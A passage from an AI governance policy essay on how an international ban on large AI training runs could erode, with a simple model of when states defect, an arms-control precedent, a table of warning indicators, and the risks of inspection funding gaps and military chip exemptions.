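If winning the race is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a state should stay in the agreement unless its chance of winning is above 74%. This threshold depends heavily on what leaders believe. If they value winning at twice the agreement and put the risk of catastrophe at 30%, they should stay unless their chance of winning is above 71%. If, after a quiet generation, they value winning the same but put the risk at 5%, the threshold falls to 53%. The model is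 crude because it treats losing the race and suffering a catastrophe as equally bad, when most governments would rather lose. Still, it shows how a successful ban could undermine itself by leaving leaders with no experience of the danger.

Arms control has decayed in this way before. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had no end date, but its inspections ended on schedule in 2001. The United States accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014 and withdrew from it in 2019.

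### Signs of weakening

Each year, the coalition should publish a few figures that would reveal declining commitment. The thresholds below are judgements and assume a compute limit near 10^24 FLOP.

| Sign | What to count | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Exemptions | H100-equivalents in each country that need no licence | At 1,000, enough to reach the limit in 12 days |
| Late renewals | Chips kept running by emergency extensions | When 1% have needed them for over 30 days |
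| Unfunded inspections | Unpaid contributions, vacant posts and cancelled visits | When inspectors miss a scheduled round |
| Unlicensed military fleets | Chips delivered to armed forces without working locks, and sites closed to inspectors | At the first unexplained delivery or refusal |

Under the draft treaty, only executive council members would pay into the regular budget, which funds inspections. While the council has two members, either could leave inspectors short of money by withholding its contribution, without withdrawing from the treaty. An endowment paid in advance, or a small fee on every new chip, would make this harder.

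The scheme would probably fail first through a military exemption, which governments might demand before joining. They could reasonably argue that no army can depend on a rival's signature. But 10,000 exempt H100s could exceed the draft's training limit in 28 hours, and other governments would soon want exemptions of the same size. Military chips should therefore carry the same locks and count towards the same national totals. Inspectors could check the chips' seals and numbers without seeing what they are used for. If a government won't accept this, the others should treat its military chips as unlocked when they calculate how quickly it could break the ban.
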